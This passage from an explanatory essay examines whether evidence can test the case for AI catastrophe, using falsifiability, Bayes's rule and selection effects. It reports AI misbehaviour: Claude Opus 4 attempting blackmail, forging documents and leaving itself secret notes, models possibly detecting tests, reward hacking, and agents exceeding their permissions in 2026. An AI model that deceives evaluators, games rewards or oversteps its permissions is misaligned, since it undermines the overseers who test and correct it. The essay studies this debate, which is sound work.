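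One of the sceptics' more informative questions may be settled before then. It asks whether, by 2030, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it has sought power, for instance by hacking or by getting around its developers' limits. The median sceptic gave this 5% and the median concerned participant 30%. AI systems did behave this way in the incidents of 2026, but whether any developer's response counts as disabling or destroying a system depends on how strictly one reads the question. A yes would hardly bring the two groups' estimates of the risk closer together. The concerned group's median would be 30% after a yes and about 18% after a no, while the sceptics' would be 0.20% and 0.12%.

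All of these probabilities date from 2021 to 2023, and some now look too low. Wallace gave Possibility 10%. Thorstad gave Incentives 20% and three other reviewers gave it 50%, before there was a large market for AI agents. These reviewers might well choose higher figures now.

Experts were still divided in 2026, but those who wrote about the argument that year mostly disputed its later steps rather than the prospect of powerful AI. Thorstad's paper challenges instrumental convergence, and Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagree chiefly about whether people can make superintelligent systems safe.

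## Whether evidence can count against the case as a whole

A forecast with a deadline can be checked once the deadline passes. The conclusion of the case for catastrophe is harder to check, because it concerns AI systems that nobody has built and an outcome that few people, if any, would survive to record. Some critics go further and think that proponents hold their views in such a way that no observation could count against them.

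### Why a failed prediction rarely settles anything

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist must combine it with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, at least one of the hypothesis and these assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

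Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this choice twice. Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were no further planets. He calculated where another one would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades without finding it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, so this time the error was in Newton's theory.

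Karl Popper complained about people who always change something other than their theory. He thought Marxists had begun with testable predictions about the coming revolution. When these failed, they reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed, which in his view saved the theory but made it unscientific. But he accepted an extra assumption if it made a theory easier to refute, as Le Verrier's did by telling astronomers where to look.

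Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, developed this into a test in 1970. He said a research programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. An adjustment is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them succeed. It is degenerating if it only accommodates known facts. By this test, proposing Neptune was a progressive adjustment and proposing Vulcan was not. Lakatos thought supporters could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, as long as they admitted its poor record.

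Yudkowsky and Soares's core claim is roughly that if developers use anything like current methods to train AI systems far more capable than people, those systems will have aims that lead them to kill everyone. They add assumptions about who will build such systems, how quickly the systems will improve and what early misbehaviour will look like. The core claim of Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize is that developers can keep AI safe by finding and fixing faults, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. When a system misbehaves, they can say that the fault was rare, that somebody provoked it, or that the next version will be better.

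An AI system's good behaviour in a safety test counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's case only if the system would have revealed its aims in the test. S.K., in *Mechanize Work’s essay on unfalsifiable doom*, thinks the leading systems can probably tell when somebody is testing them. That might be an ad hoc explanation that saves the theory, but it makes new predictions. If test awareness explains the good behaviour, a system should behave worse when a test is harder to distinguish from real use, and worse still if researchers find and suppress the part of the network that detects tests. If its behaviour stayed good in both conditions, anyone who still blamed test awareness would only be protecting the theory's central claim from the evidence.

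### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett and colleagues ask proponents for a theory that has passed tests on earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They think the theory would most naturally predict that some of today's systems plot to kill everyone, but people rarely, if ever, catch one doing so.

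In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could raise the same doubt about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to suspect a plot without specific evidence.

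The comparison ignores how the reasons for friendliness affect what we can infer from it. We know a great deal about why people bring cookies to work, and nobody has rewarded this colleague thousands of times for seeming generous. A salesperson is a closer comparison. Customers sensibly discount a salesperson's warmth because the salesperson is paid to be warm, but they don't ignore it altogether. They would learn more from how the salesperson treats someone with no money to spend.

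Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment long before language models, have responded to events. According to the essay, the two did not foresee such models, or that it would be easy to make systems this capable behave in a friendly way. Yet whenever new evidence seemed to challenge their theory, they said it had been compatible with that evidence all along. Barnett and colleagues compare this to theology and contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which is wrong but, in their view, at least starts from observations, however badly interpreted.

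The blogger SE Gyges made a similar accusation in 2026. *Against Doom & Pause AI* names two expectations that have failed. The first was that a powerful AI might arise in somebody's basement and improve itself very quickly. Today's systems need so much electricity and computing power that only about five companies work at the frontier, so there are far fewer places to watch. The second was that human values would be very hard to convey to a machine, but language models learn what people value quite easily. Gyges infers that the pessimists' conclusion was never based on the evidence, because it stayed the same when these expectations failed.

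Gyges is right that anyone who feared catastrophe partly because of the basement scenario should now be less afraid. That scenario was one way a system could surprise the world, so discounting it should lower the estimate of the total risk. But it was never part of Carlsmith's six premises or Grace's outline, so neither author has to defend it.

Defenders dispute the second example. They say they always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and doubted only that it would care. On this account, language models have met their expectation. The dispute is partly about who wrote what fifteen years ago, but the reply also commits them to the observable prediction that AI systems will sometimes act against what they know about good behaviour. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that chatbots have fed the delusions of vulnerable users during long conversations, although the same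 chatbots readily describe this as harmful when asked about it in the abstract. This fits the reply well, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it as evidence after the fact and do not cite an earlier prediction of it.

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* calls it perhaps unfairly demanding to expect early writers on AI risk to have described the present approach, language models, and given it a serious probability. That seems fair, and failing to predict something is a smaller fault than predicting the opposite. But the failure matters if someone claims near-certainty about how AI will end based on a special understanding of intelligence, because that understanding gave little warning of the field's most important development.

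### What the misbehaviour shows

Yudkowsky and Soares do say their theory makes predictions about present systems. They believe training gives AI systems strange drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness, so the systems should be useful in ordinary situations and go wrong in unusual ones. They say their six examples of misbehaviour look just like what this theory predicts. Besides the blackmail and the cheating, the examples include an early version of Claude Opus 4 that forged legal documents and left itself secret notes, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".

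Barnett and colleagues find these failings recognisably human and conclude that every item on the list better fits a theory of "human drives", including the one involving Hitler, since he was human.

S.K. replies that the strange part is how Grok reacted to its instructions, not the human content of what it said. An xAI employee had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, and hardly any ordinary person would respond by adopting the persona of a robotic Hitler. S.K. also mentions a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged its users to post about it online. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that two chatbots left to talk to each other can drift into bizarre gibberish, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when playing Minecraft, kept walling other players into a small box to "protect" them.

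Language models learn from human writing, so both theories predict that much of their misbehaviour will resemble human misbehaviour. The examples that distinguish the theories are those a person would be unlikely to produce. These favour Yudkowsky and Soares, at least on the narrow question of whether the systems are odd, but a walled-in Minecraft player is poor evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone.

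Proponents also need to show that their prediction was their own. In reply to the claim that Yudkowsky or MIRI had foreseen how modern systems would misbehave, a commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that researchers knew about one such failure long before. In a 1998 paper, an AI agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target rode in circles, because its designers rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away. In 2004 a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track earned its reward by going up and down the same straight stretch.

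This weakens the claim to have predicted that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards, since anyone who knew the field would have predicted it. It doesn't affect the claim that such failures will continue and become more dangerous in much more capable systems, which the bicycle example could not have tested.

### Support without a direct test

Astronomers say that in about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant. Nobody will check this soon, but the same theory describes stars of other ages and masses, and astronomers can observe stars at every stage. A forecast about a distant event can be well supported if other observations test the theory behind it. Barnett and colleagues ask for this kind of support, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is more about whether anyone has met the standard than about the standard itself.

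Proponents often reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. A club chess player who faces the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. But we know how strong chess programs are because they have played many games, and we know that chess has a winner. The theory that an AI system would compete against humanity as a whole, with the goal of winning, needs separate support. A correct theory of an outcome also usually predicts something about what happens before it. For example, an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will strike the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month.

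In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender argued that some dangerous behaviour shouldn't be expected until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how an AI system might deceive its trainers, the defender reasoned, that is some reason to worry that a superhuman system will work it out too. The defender also complained that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. The defender's reasoning shows that such deception is possible, but not how likely training is to produce a system that would attempt it. An experiment built to provoke the behaviour doesn't show how likely that is either, unless it resembles the way developers really train their systems.

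S.K. similarly explains the lack of plots against humanity by saying that no present model could survive without people or take over from them, so it would gain nothing by trying. If that is correct, the absence of plots today is only slight evidence against the core claim. The same absence would be much stronger evidence in systems that could succeed. The dispute about having "one try" is about whether anyone would get the chance to learn from that evidence.

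A claim can be true even if no observation could test it. It may be raining now on a planet beyond the observable universe, but we will never find out. Popper used falsifiability to separate science from non-science, and did not think it separated truth from falsehood. If no evidence before a catastrophe could bear on whether it will happen, then evidence should not change our estimate of how likely it is. This is as much a problem for a confident pessimist as for a confident optimist, because the confidence of both would then depend on their initial assumptions.

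Lawfare's reviewer called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewer suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares could not settle them. Calling the thesis unproven is a much weaker criticism than calling it unfalsifiable. Research on current systems bears on the first question, and events already provide part of the answer to the third.

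### What Bayes's rule requires of both sides

Bayes's rule makes it possible to check whether someone is treating evidence fairly. In the form that uses odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives the case for catastrophe a 50% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 1. She thinks a new AI system has a 30% chance of seriously misbehaving in testing if the case is right, and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Misbehaviour is three times as likely if the case is right, so seeing it should move her to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

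She must now also count good behaviour as evidence against the case. Good behaviour has a 70% chance if the case is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong, so seeing it should lower her estimate to about 44%. Before the test, she expects a 20% chance of rising to 75% and an 80% chance of falling to 44%, which average out to the 50% she started with. Whatever the evidence, if one result would raise her estimate, the other must lower it, although the fall can be much smaller than the rise.

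The table shows how much smaller. Each row starts from 50%.

| Chance of misbehaviour if the case is right | Chance of misbehaviour if the case is wrong | Estimate after misbehaviour | Estimate after good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| 3% | 1% | 75% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Misbehaviour is equally strong evidence for the theory in the first three rows, but its absence should lower a proponent's confidence by very different amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour as a striking success for their theory and friendliness as hardly any evidence against it. They can do this consistently only if they are close to the third row, where even someone who accepts the theory expects a system to pass the test. Someone who says the theory made misbehaviour very likely is in the first row, and would have had to give up most of her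 confidence if the systems had behaved well. The fourth row represents the bicycle example, where seeing a failure should change nobody's mind because everyone expected it anyway.

Small effects can also add up. In the second row, ten systems that behaved well would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 8% if the tests were independent. They wouldn't be, because developers train their systems in similar ways and the tests may share a flaw. But a proponent who calls each good result weak evidence should say how many would matter.

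The number of tests also matters for misbehaviour. Suppose researchers test a hundred systems in the situation of the third row, again treated as independent. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one that misbehaves if the case is right, and a 63% chance if it is wrong. Learning only that they found one should move the reader from 50% to 60%, whereas misbehaviour in a single tested system would move the reader to 75%. A list of alarming incidents drawn from millions of conversations is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The rate of such incidents would be much more informative, so Barnett and colleagues are right to stress how rare they are.

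The same arithmetic bears on Gyges's inference from the pessimists' unchanged position. An unsigned online profile, Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gives his probability of doom as 99%. Suppose someone that confident sees two independent expectations fail. If each failure is three times as likely when the case is wrong, her estimate should fall to about 92%. If each is only slightly more likely when the case is wrong, with the 9 to 7 ratio for good behaviour in the second row, it should fall to about 98%. In either case she would sound as worried as before. Other events, such as AI progressing faster than most people expected, may also have raised her estimate. An unchanged conclusion is therefore a reason to ask for the calculation, but it doesn't prove that nobody did one.

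Optimists can conceal a failure to update in the same way. Using the figures from the second row, an optimist who gives the case 1% should go up to about 3% after seeing one system misbehave. She can truthfully say that she still thinks catastrophe very unlikely. After three independent incidents of that strength, she should be at about 21%. If she still says catastrophe is very unlikely, she has been starting again from 1% after each incident instead of from her updated estimate.

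### What would make an optimist worry

If millions of friendly conversations count in favour of optimism, as Barnett and colleagues say, then unfriendly behaviour must count against it. They do not say how much unfriendly behaviour, or what kind, would change their minds. The comparison with the colleague implies that specific evidence of a plot would. They also expect the most plausible future risks to have direct precedents in today's systems, such as flattery and exploiting badly designed rewards, so a dangerous kind of failure with no precedent would count against their view.

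Gyges is more explicit, choosing arguments that overlap as little as possible and believing that the case for doom would become considerably stronger if any one of them proved wrong. One, from the optimists' website, is that even superhuman AI will remain much more controllable than people for the foreseeable future, because each controllable generation can help to control the next. Another, from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that ordinary research has a good chance of solving alignment for agents like today's within ten years. The one argument Gyges considers shaky is about energy. Much more efficient computers or algorithms might allow AI systems to grow quickly after all, which would be a reason to worry.

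These commitments are better than none, but most are hard to score. "The foreseeable future" has no end date, and people could argue for years over whether researchers had solved alignment for a particular kind of agent. Gyges accuses the pessimists of having no specific condition under which they would concede. The pessimists could fairly ask how wrong "very wrong" has to be before one of these technical arguments fails.

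The unauthorised actions by AI agents that developers disclosed in 2026 were a partial test. They fit the expectation that new failures would resemble old ones, since an agent that oversteps its limits to do better at a task is behaving somewhat like the bicycle. Nobody found an AI planning to kill everyone. But Barnett and colleagues relied on a trend towards more controllable models, and anyone who expected that trend to continue as developers gave agents more independence should have been surprised and should now be less confident.

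In a passage that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes, Anthropic had earlier reported that extreme actions, such as attempted blackmail, were rare and hard to elicit in the final version of Claude Opus 4, but still more common than in previous models. This reversal shows that a newer version is not automatically safer. One reversal doesn't show that patching fails, though, and a more capable model can attempt things that previous ones couldn't.

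How much optimists should have changed their views in 2026 depends on how likely they would have thought such incidents a year earlier, and few of them had written down a number. The nearest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's question about developers disabling a power-seeking system, to which the median sceptic gave 5% and the median concerned participant gave 30%. If the answer is yes, the concerned group will have given the event six times the probability that the sceptics did, which would be good evidence that they understand the near future of AI better.

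### What each side predicted in advance

Some of Yudkowsky's predictions have failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review also mentions Malthus's forecast of disaster from population growth and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Shariatmadari adds that a person can be overconfident and a serial prophet of doom and still be right. That is true, but Yudkowsky's record is a reason to give his confidence less weight and to rely more on arguments that others can check.

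Yudkowsky did better against Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expected AI to progress more smoothly. In 2021 they each estimated the probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Longterm Wiki counts the result as a win for Yudkowsky. By Bayes's rule, it should double the odds on his view of AI progress relative to Christiano's, which is a useful but modest change. It is not evidence for the general case for catastrophic risk over its critics' views, since Christiano also takes the danger seriously.

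The most detailed forecast by anyone on the worried side is a story Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, describing each year up to 2026. Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith's argument one of its highest estimates, went through the results in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had said that by 2025 the exciting work would be making models run longer, in groups that check each other's output, instead of making them bigger. He had also predicted that capable agents would arrive in 2025 and the AI assistant in 2026. He foresaw a struggle between the United States and China over chips, but put it two years too late.

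Other parts of the story were wrong. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse because new factories took longer than he thought. He predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political worlds with their own technology. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he finds the true effect hard to measure. He guessed that developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He also underestimated how many people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026. He expected hundreds of millions, and says the true number is in the billions.

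One of his predictions concerns the dispute itself. He wrote that safety researchers would invent situations in which an AI system could gain by treachery, that the results would be confusing, and that people would argue about what they meant. As a control, he suggested checking whether people could also talk the same systems into professing a particular religion. If they could, getting the systems to agree to something terrible would prove little. Collier confirms that such arguments were common in 2025. The prediction was good, but it favours neither side because it described a debate that neither would win.

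| Prediction | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology destroys humanity by 2010 | Yudkowsky | wrong |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, at least 16% likely | Yudkowsky | happened |
| The same, 8% likely | Christiano | happened |
| The same, but not until 2035 | median superforecaster | ten years too late |
| Capable AI agents by 2025, assistants by 2026 | Kokotajlo | right |
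| AI propaganda splits the internet by 2026 | Kokotajlo | mostly wrong |
| Chip shortage eases in 2024 | Kokotajlo | wrong |
| Confusing and disputed tests of AI treachery | Kokotajlo | right |
| Superhuman AI stays more controllable than people | optimists whom Gyges cites | not yet known |
| Ordinary research aligns agents like today's within ten years | Millidge | not yet known |

These few well-known predictions are not a representative sample of what either side has said. As they stand, they favour people who expected fast progress, and they should raise the probability a sceptic assigns to Carlsmith's Possibility and Incentives premises. Kokotajlo's revision of the older picture, which replaced a program in a basement with large commercial models working in groups, also passes Lakatos's test, because it led to new predictions, several of which came true.

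Hardly any of the settled predictions concern what goals AI systems will have or whether they could overpower humanity. Someone could have expected every one of Kokotajlo's successes and still have thought that alignment would be easy. The optimists' predictions do concern control, but none of those in the table has reached its date. To test the later premises, both sides would have to give odds on the same observation before the result is known. For example, they could predict how often agents with more independence will exceed their permissions next year, in tests the agents can't distinguish from real work. An optimist who expects patching to succeed should predict that the rate will fall. A pessimist who also expects it to fall, because the systems are learning to hide, should name another measurement for which their predictions differ.

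## How selection makes an argument look undefeated

Until someone can test its later premises, many people will judge the case for catastrophe partly by who accepts it. The argument looks strong if most people who know it in detail believe it and nearly all of them think each sceptic has made a mistake. But a bad argument can look just as strong, because people who find an early step unconvincing tend to stop listening before they learn the details.

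*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's explanation of how this selection works. Someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. She listens to a first round of arguments, and how convincing they seem to her depends partly on their real strength and partly on chance. If they don't seem convincing enough, she loses interest. Otherwise, she tells a believer her remaining doubts, hears a second round of arguments in reply, and decides again. Only people who happened to find the earlier arguments convincing therefore hear the later ones.

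### Five plausible steps

Trammell finds the result more disturbing when the case is a long, vague chain of steps that each seem plausible. Suppose there are five steps, and each person has an independent 80% chance of accepting each one and leaves at the first step she rejects. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 people.

| Step | People who hear it | People who leave there | Share of its hearers who end up as believers |
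|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 41% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 51% |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 64% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 80% |

Only 328 of the 1,000 end up believing the conclusion. But among those who have heard the whole argument, believers outnumber sceptics by four to one, because only 82 of the 672 sceptics have heard it all. Every sceptic left because of a step that 80% of its hearers accept, so a believer who looks into any one sceptic's objection will find that most people who have heard the disputed step accept it. All of this would be true whether or not the argument was sound.

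A commenter on Logan Zoellner's post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* suspects that, among a dozen AI risk sceptics, a majority would support each point the case depends on. This holds in the example, where about 70% of the 672 sceptics would accept any given step if they went on to judge all five. But majority support for each step is no reason to think the sceptics are wrong. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 33% chance, so anyone who adopts the majority view at every step and then believes the conclusion is overconfident.

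The same commenter lists sceptics who think AGI is science fiction, engineers who expect to solve alignment in time, people who think intelligence has little to do with power, and people who expect AI to be benevolent. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* adds objections based on market prices and on the long record of false alarms about the end of the world. One would expect this variety if sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Some of their positions contradict each other, so they can't all be right, but if the argument needs every step, it fails if any one of these objections is right.

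### When the filter tells us something

Some of the simplifications in Trammell's model matter little. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Charlie Steiner suggests that people may sample all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole subject rather than with one step, but he doubts that this changes much.

The model also assumes that someone who rejects a step gives up the conclusion. *Varieties of Doom* describes "doom" as having many parts, each entangled with all the others, so a person might reject one part and stay worried because of another. If there were two separate five-step chains, and people judged them independently, 55% would accept at least one, compared with 33% for a single chain. The additional believers would not be evidence that either chain is sound.

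People's judgements of different steps are probably not independent. In an extreme case, 80% of people would trust this sort of reasoning and accept all five steps, while the other 20% would distrust it and reject the first step. Only people who accept the whole argument would then know the later steps.

The most important assumption is that people are as likely to accept a false step as a true one. Suppose instead that the third step contains an error, and enough people notice it that only 60% accept the step. The number of believers falls from 328 to 246. But among people who have heard the whole argument, believers still outnumber sceptics by four to one, because those who noticed the error left before the end. The number of people who leave at each step would reveal the error, but hardly anyone records it.

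Agreement among those who remain would mean more if they were better judges. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few people contribute far more than everyone else, so a small group might believe something unusual because few others can follow the reasoning. Outsiders can't easily distinguish such a group from one misled by selection. They need evidence of good judgement that doesn't depend on accepting the argument, such as a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

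Raemon, another commenter, was slow to accept the case for AI risk because a clever person might have made it sound convincing even if it was false. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly from reading replies by critics such as the economist Robin Hanson and finding that they didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agrees that poor replies are some evidence for an argument, but thinks the selection effect limits how much anyone can learn from them. As the table shows, a critic who left at the second step will know little about the other three, so her reply will look uninformed to those who stayed even if her objection to the second step is correct. Raemon has since seen critics address most of the real points and still doesn't find that their objections remove the danger. This is better evidence because these critics have heard most of the argument.

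### Which arguments people find and repeat

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised two related worries about the case for AI risk, one about which arguments people discover and spread, and the other about long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts.

People who already fear AI have more reason than anyone else to spend years looking for arguments that it is dangerous, and they will find some whether or not it is. Suppose a month of searching yields two plausible arguments for a true conclusion but only one for a false one. A reader who sees only a list of fifty arguments can't tell whether it took 25 months of work on a true conclusion or 50 months on a false one.

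Some arguments also spread more easily than others. Gyges thinks people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument, and the taxonomy of counterarguments includes a similar objection, that AI risk sounds like fiction and is unusually "viral". Alarming ideas do spread quickly, but so does news of a real fire. If an idea is catchy, we should give its popularity less weight as evidence, but that isn't a reason to think the idea is false.

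Bensinger has replied to Sempere that the selection argument is being used to explain too much. We can put rough limits on what it explains. Suppose the apparent strength of worthless arguments follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 will look 1.5 standard deviations stronger than a typical one, the best of 100 will look 2.5 stronger, and the best of 1,000 will look 3.2 stronger. Searching through 1,000 arguments instead of 10 therefore adds only about 1.7 standard deviations. Selection can make a worthless argument look good, but a critic who uses it to dismiss an argument that looks excellent needs some idea of how many others its proponents tried and discarded.

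Imprecise concepts make Trammell's filter more misleading, because people can accept the same sentence in different senses. Suppose 80% of people accept each of the five steps in some sense, but only 60% accept it in the sense the argument requires. If their judgements are independent, 33% will say they accept the argument, but only 8% will accept all five steps in the required senses. People could, for example, accept a claim that AI will be "goal-directed" in a sense too weak for the argument.

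1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 also quotes, adds that a movement with a weak early step will face fewer objections to its later ones. In the example, if only 40% of people accepted the first step, the number of sceptics who knew anything about the later steps would fall by half, from 472 to 236. 1a3orn compares this to an advance-fee scam, which promises a fortune in return for a small payment. An unbelievable opening story helps the scammer because it drives away people who would have asked awkward questions later. A rude leader can have a similar effect, since fewer critics will bother to read the leader's work, which then seems impossible to refute. 1a3orn doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, because belief systems that happen to work this way would tend to survive whatever their members intended. The remarks don't show how much of this has happened in the AI debate.

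### How much a long list of arguments is worth

Gyges recommends 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* for making a good case that simply having a lot of arguments is no merit. Zoellner goes further and divides all the arguments for doom he knows into "bad" and "weak" ones.

The bad arguments are long lists of claims, many of which he considers unsupported or wrong. His main example is Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities". He ignores such lists completely, because for any hundred reasons to worry, he can easily think of a hundred to be hopeful. The weak arguments are roughly that AGI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore destroy us. He thinks most of these are the same argument in different words, so he counts them all together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. He starts from 13%, the price on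 the prediction market Manifold, and says this takes him to 30%, but doubling odds of 13 to 87 gives 26 to 87, or 23%.

The result depends heavily on how many of the weak arguments are really separate. Here is how Zoellner's 13% changes if each separate argument doubles the odds.

| Separate arguments | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 99% |

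Two people can agree on the strength of each of ten arguments and still end up at 23% and 99%, because the first thinks they are versions of one argument and the second thinks they are separate. To decide who is right, one can ask whether someone who knew the first argument should have been surprised by the second. A reader who knows about the agent on the simulated bicycle should hardly be surprised by the Lego robot, since both exploited badly designed rewards. Evidence that a system behaves differently when it detects a test would tell her something new. Separate observations of this kind can add up even if each is weak.

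Zoellner also wants any good argument to fit into a sentence or two, because a longer one has more places to go wrong. He tells a commenter who had answered him at length that ten claims, each 75% likely, would have only a 0.05 probability of all being true (more exactly, 0.056). That is correct if the argument needs all ten. Another commenter objects that many sentences in a long argument only explain which argument the speaker is making, or supply background that the listener lacks. Someone else replies that leaving premises unstated doesn't make them any more probable. The calculation should therefore depend on how many premises the argument needs, stated or not, and on whether they are linked or each supports the conclusion separately.

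A different commenter argues that there are dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction, each with about a 10% chance, so a mass extinction is more than 99% likely. That figure requires at least 44 ways, all of them independent. Zoellner replies that one could equally list dozens of ways for AI to prevent a mass extinction. The commenter answers that there are a thousand ways to die and a thousand ways to be cured, and yet everyone dies. Everyone does die eventually, but that gives no reason to think that AI would add more dangers than cures. Counting dangers and safeguards can't settle the question for either side, because one safeguard might block most of the dangers, or one danger might get past most of the safeguards.

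The reply that seems most damaging to Zoellner comes from a commenter who agrees that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but thinks the arguments for survival are no better. He compares the question to asking, before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, whether people would survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. There were decent arguments either way, and the answer turned out to depend on the engineering and the pilot. If both sets of arguments are weak, anyone who discounts them ends up roughly where she started. Zoellner starts from 13%, while the commenter starts from 50% for lack of evidence either way. They disagree much more about that starting point than about the arguments.

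A weak argument can even count against its own conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats each argument as a data point and accounts for people choosing which ones to present. If an advocate shows you her best argument and it is poor, she probably doesn't have a better one. Suppose an advocate would have a strong argument 70% of the time if her claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A listener who starts out 50% confident in the claim and hears only a weak argument should drop to about 27%. For the same reason, a critic who answers the case for AI risk with a poor objection may leave a reasonable listener more worried. But this reasoning applies only if the speaker was trying to give her best argument, so a stranger's remark on social media is little evidence of how strong the best argument is.

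### Filters on the sceptics' side

The same processes can make scepticism look undefeated. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will look for rebuttals, find the good ones satisfying, and often stop before reading the answers to them. Gyges, who compiled a reading list of essays against doom, admits to having once read about half of Millidge's posts on alignment, decided they were probably true, and mostly not thought about them again. In *Fear of persuasion*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Robin Hanson observes that holding a mistaken belief can shape which arguments a person has seen and constructed. This happens to people on every side and needn't involve dishonesty.

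Zoellner's thread shows both filters. Some commenters asked whether he had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and one compared him to a person who dismisses claims in computer science without having read a textbook. Zoellner refused to read 500 pages before anyone would explain their beliefs. If critics must read 500 pages before they may object, most will give up first. But if nothing longer than two sentences counts as a good argument, Zoellner is unlikely to hear the arguments that might change his mind. Nobody could dismiss one commenter's objection for lack of reading. This commenter had read the Sequences and still found no strong argument in them for the claims about human values and utility functions that, in the commenter's view, the case for doom relies on.

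Zoellner's starting point may also be the product of selection. The Manifold question is whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, and several commenters pointed out that nobody could collect on a "yes", so anyone who wants to win should bet "no" whatever they believe. Zoellner answered that surveys of experts give similar figures, and that people on Manifold probably answer in good faith because they aren't betting real money. His defence is reasonable, but it means the market is little more than another survey.

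Selection can also hide arguments. One commenter claimed that some of the best arguments for doom explain how to build a dangerous AI, so people shouldn't publish them, and anyone who asks for arguments in public will see only the weaker ones. That may be true, but nobody can check an unpublished argument, and believers could use this excuse however weak their evidence was. Another commenter noted that software would be full of security holes if its developers kept flaws secret for the same reason.

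Ideas that make people comfortable about AI also spread by selection. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or even good. It describes culture as a huge search in which people combine and alter existing ideas, and the versions that resolve some discomfort tend to survive. People who build AI and worry about it have an obvious discomfort of this kind. A sceptic who explains the fear of AI by selection should expect others to explain her optimism the same way, and neither explanation shows whether the belief is true.

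### Getting people to hear the whole case

Trammell expects that if people chosen at random had to hear out all the arguments, most would not be persuaded. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the whole case for catastrophe, the whole case against it, or something unrelated of the same length, and asking everyone for the probability of catastrophe before and after. They would have to count the people who stopped reading, since leaving them out would reintroduce the selection effect. Both sides would also have to agree on the text in advance. Grace says that the gaps she finds in the basic case may have been filled in countless writings she hasn't read, so without that agreement a believer could always say that the participants had read the wrong version.

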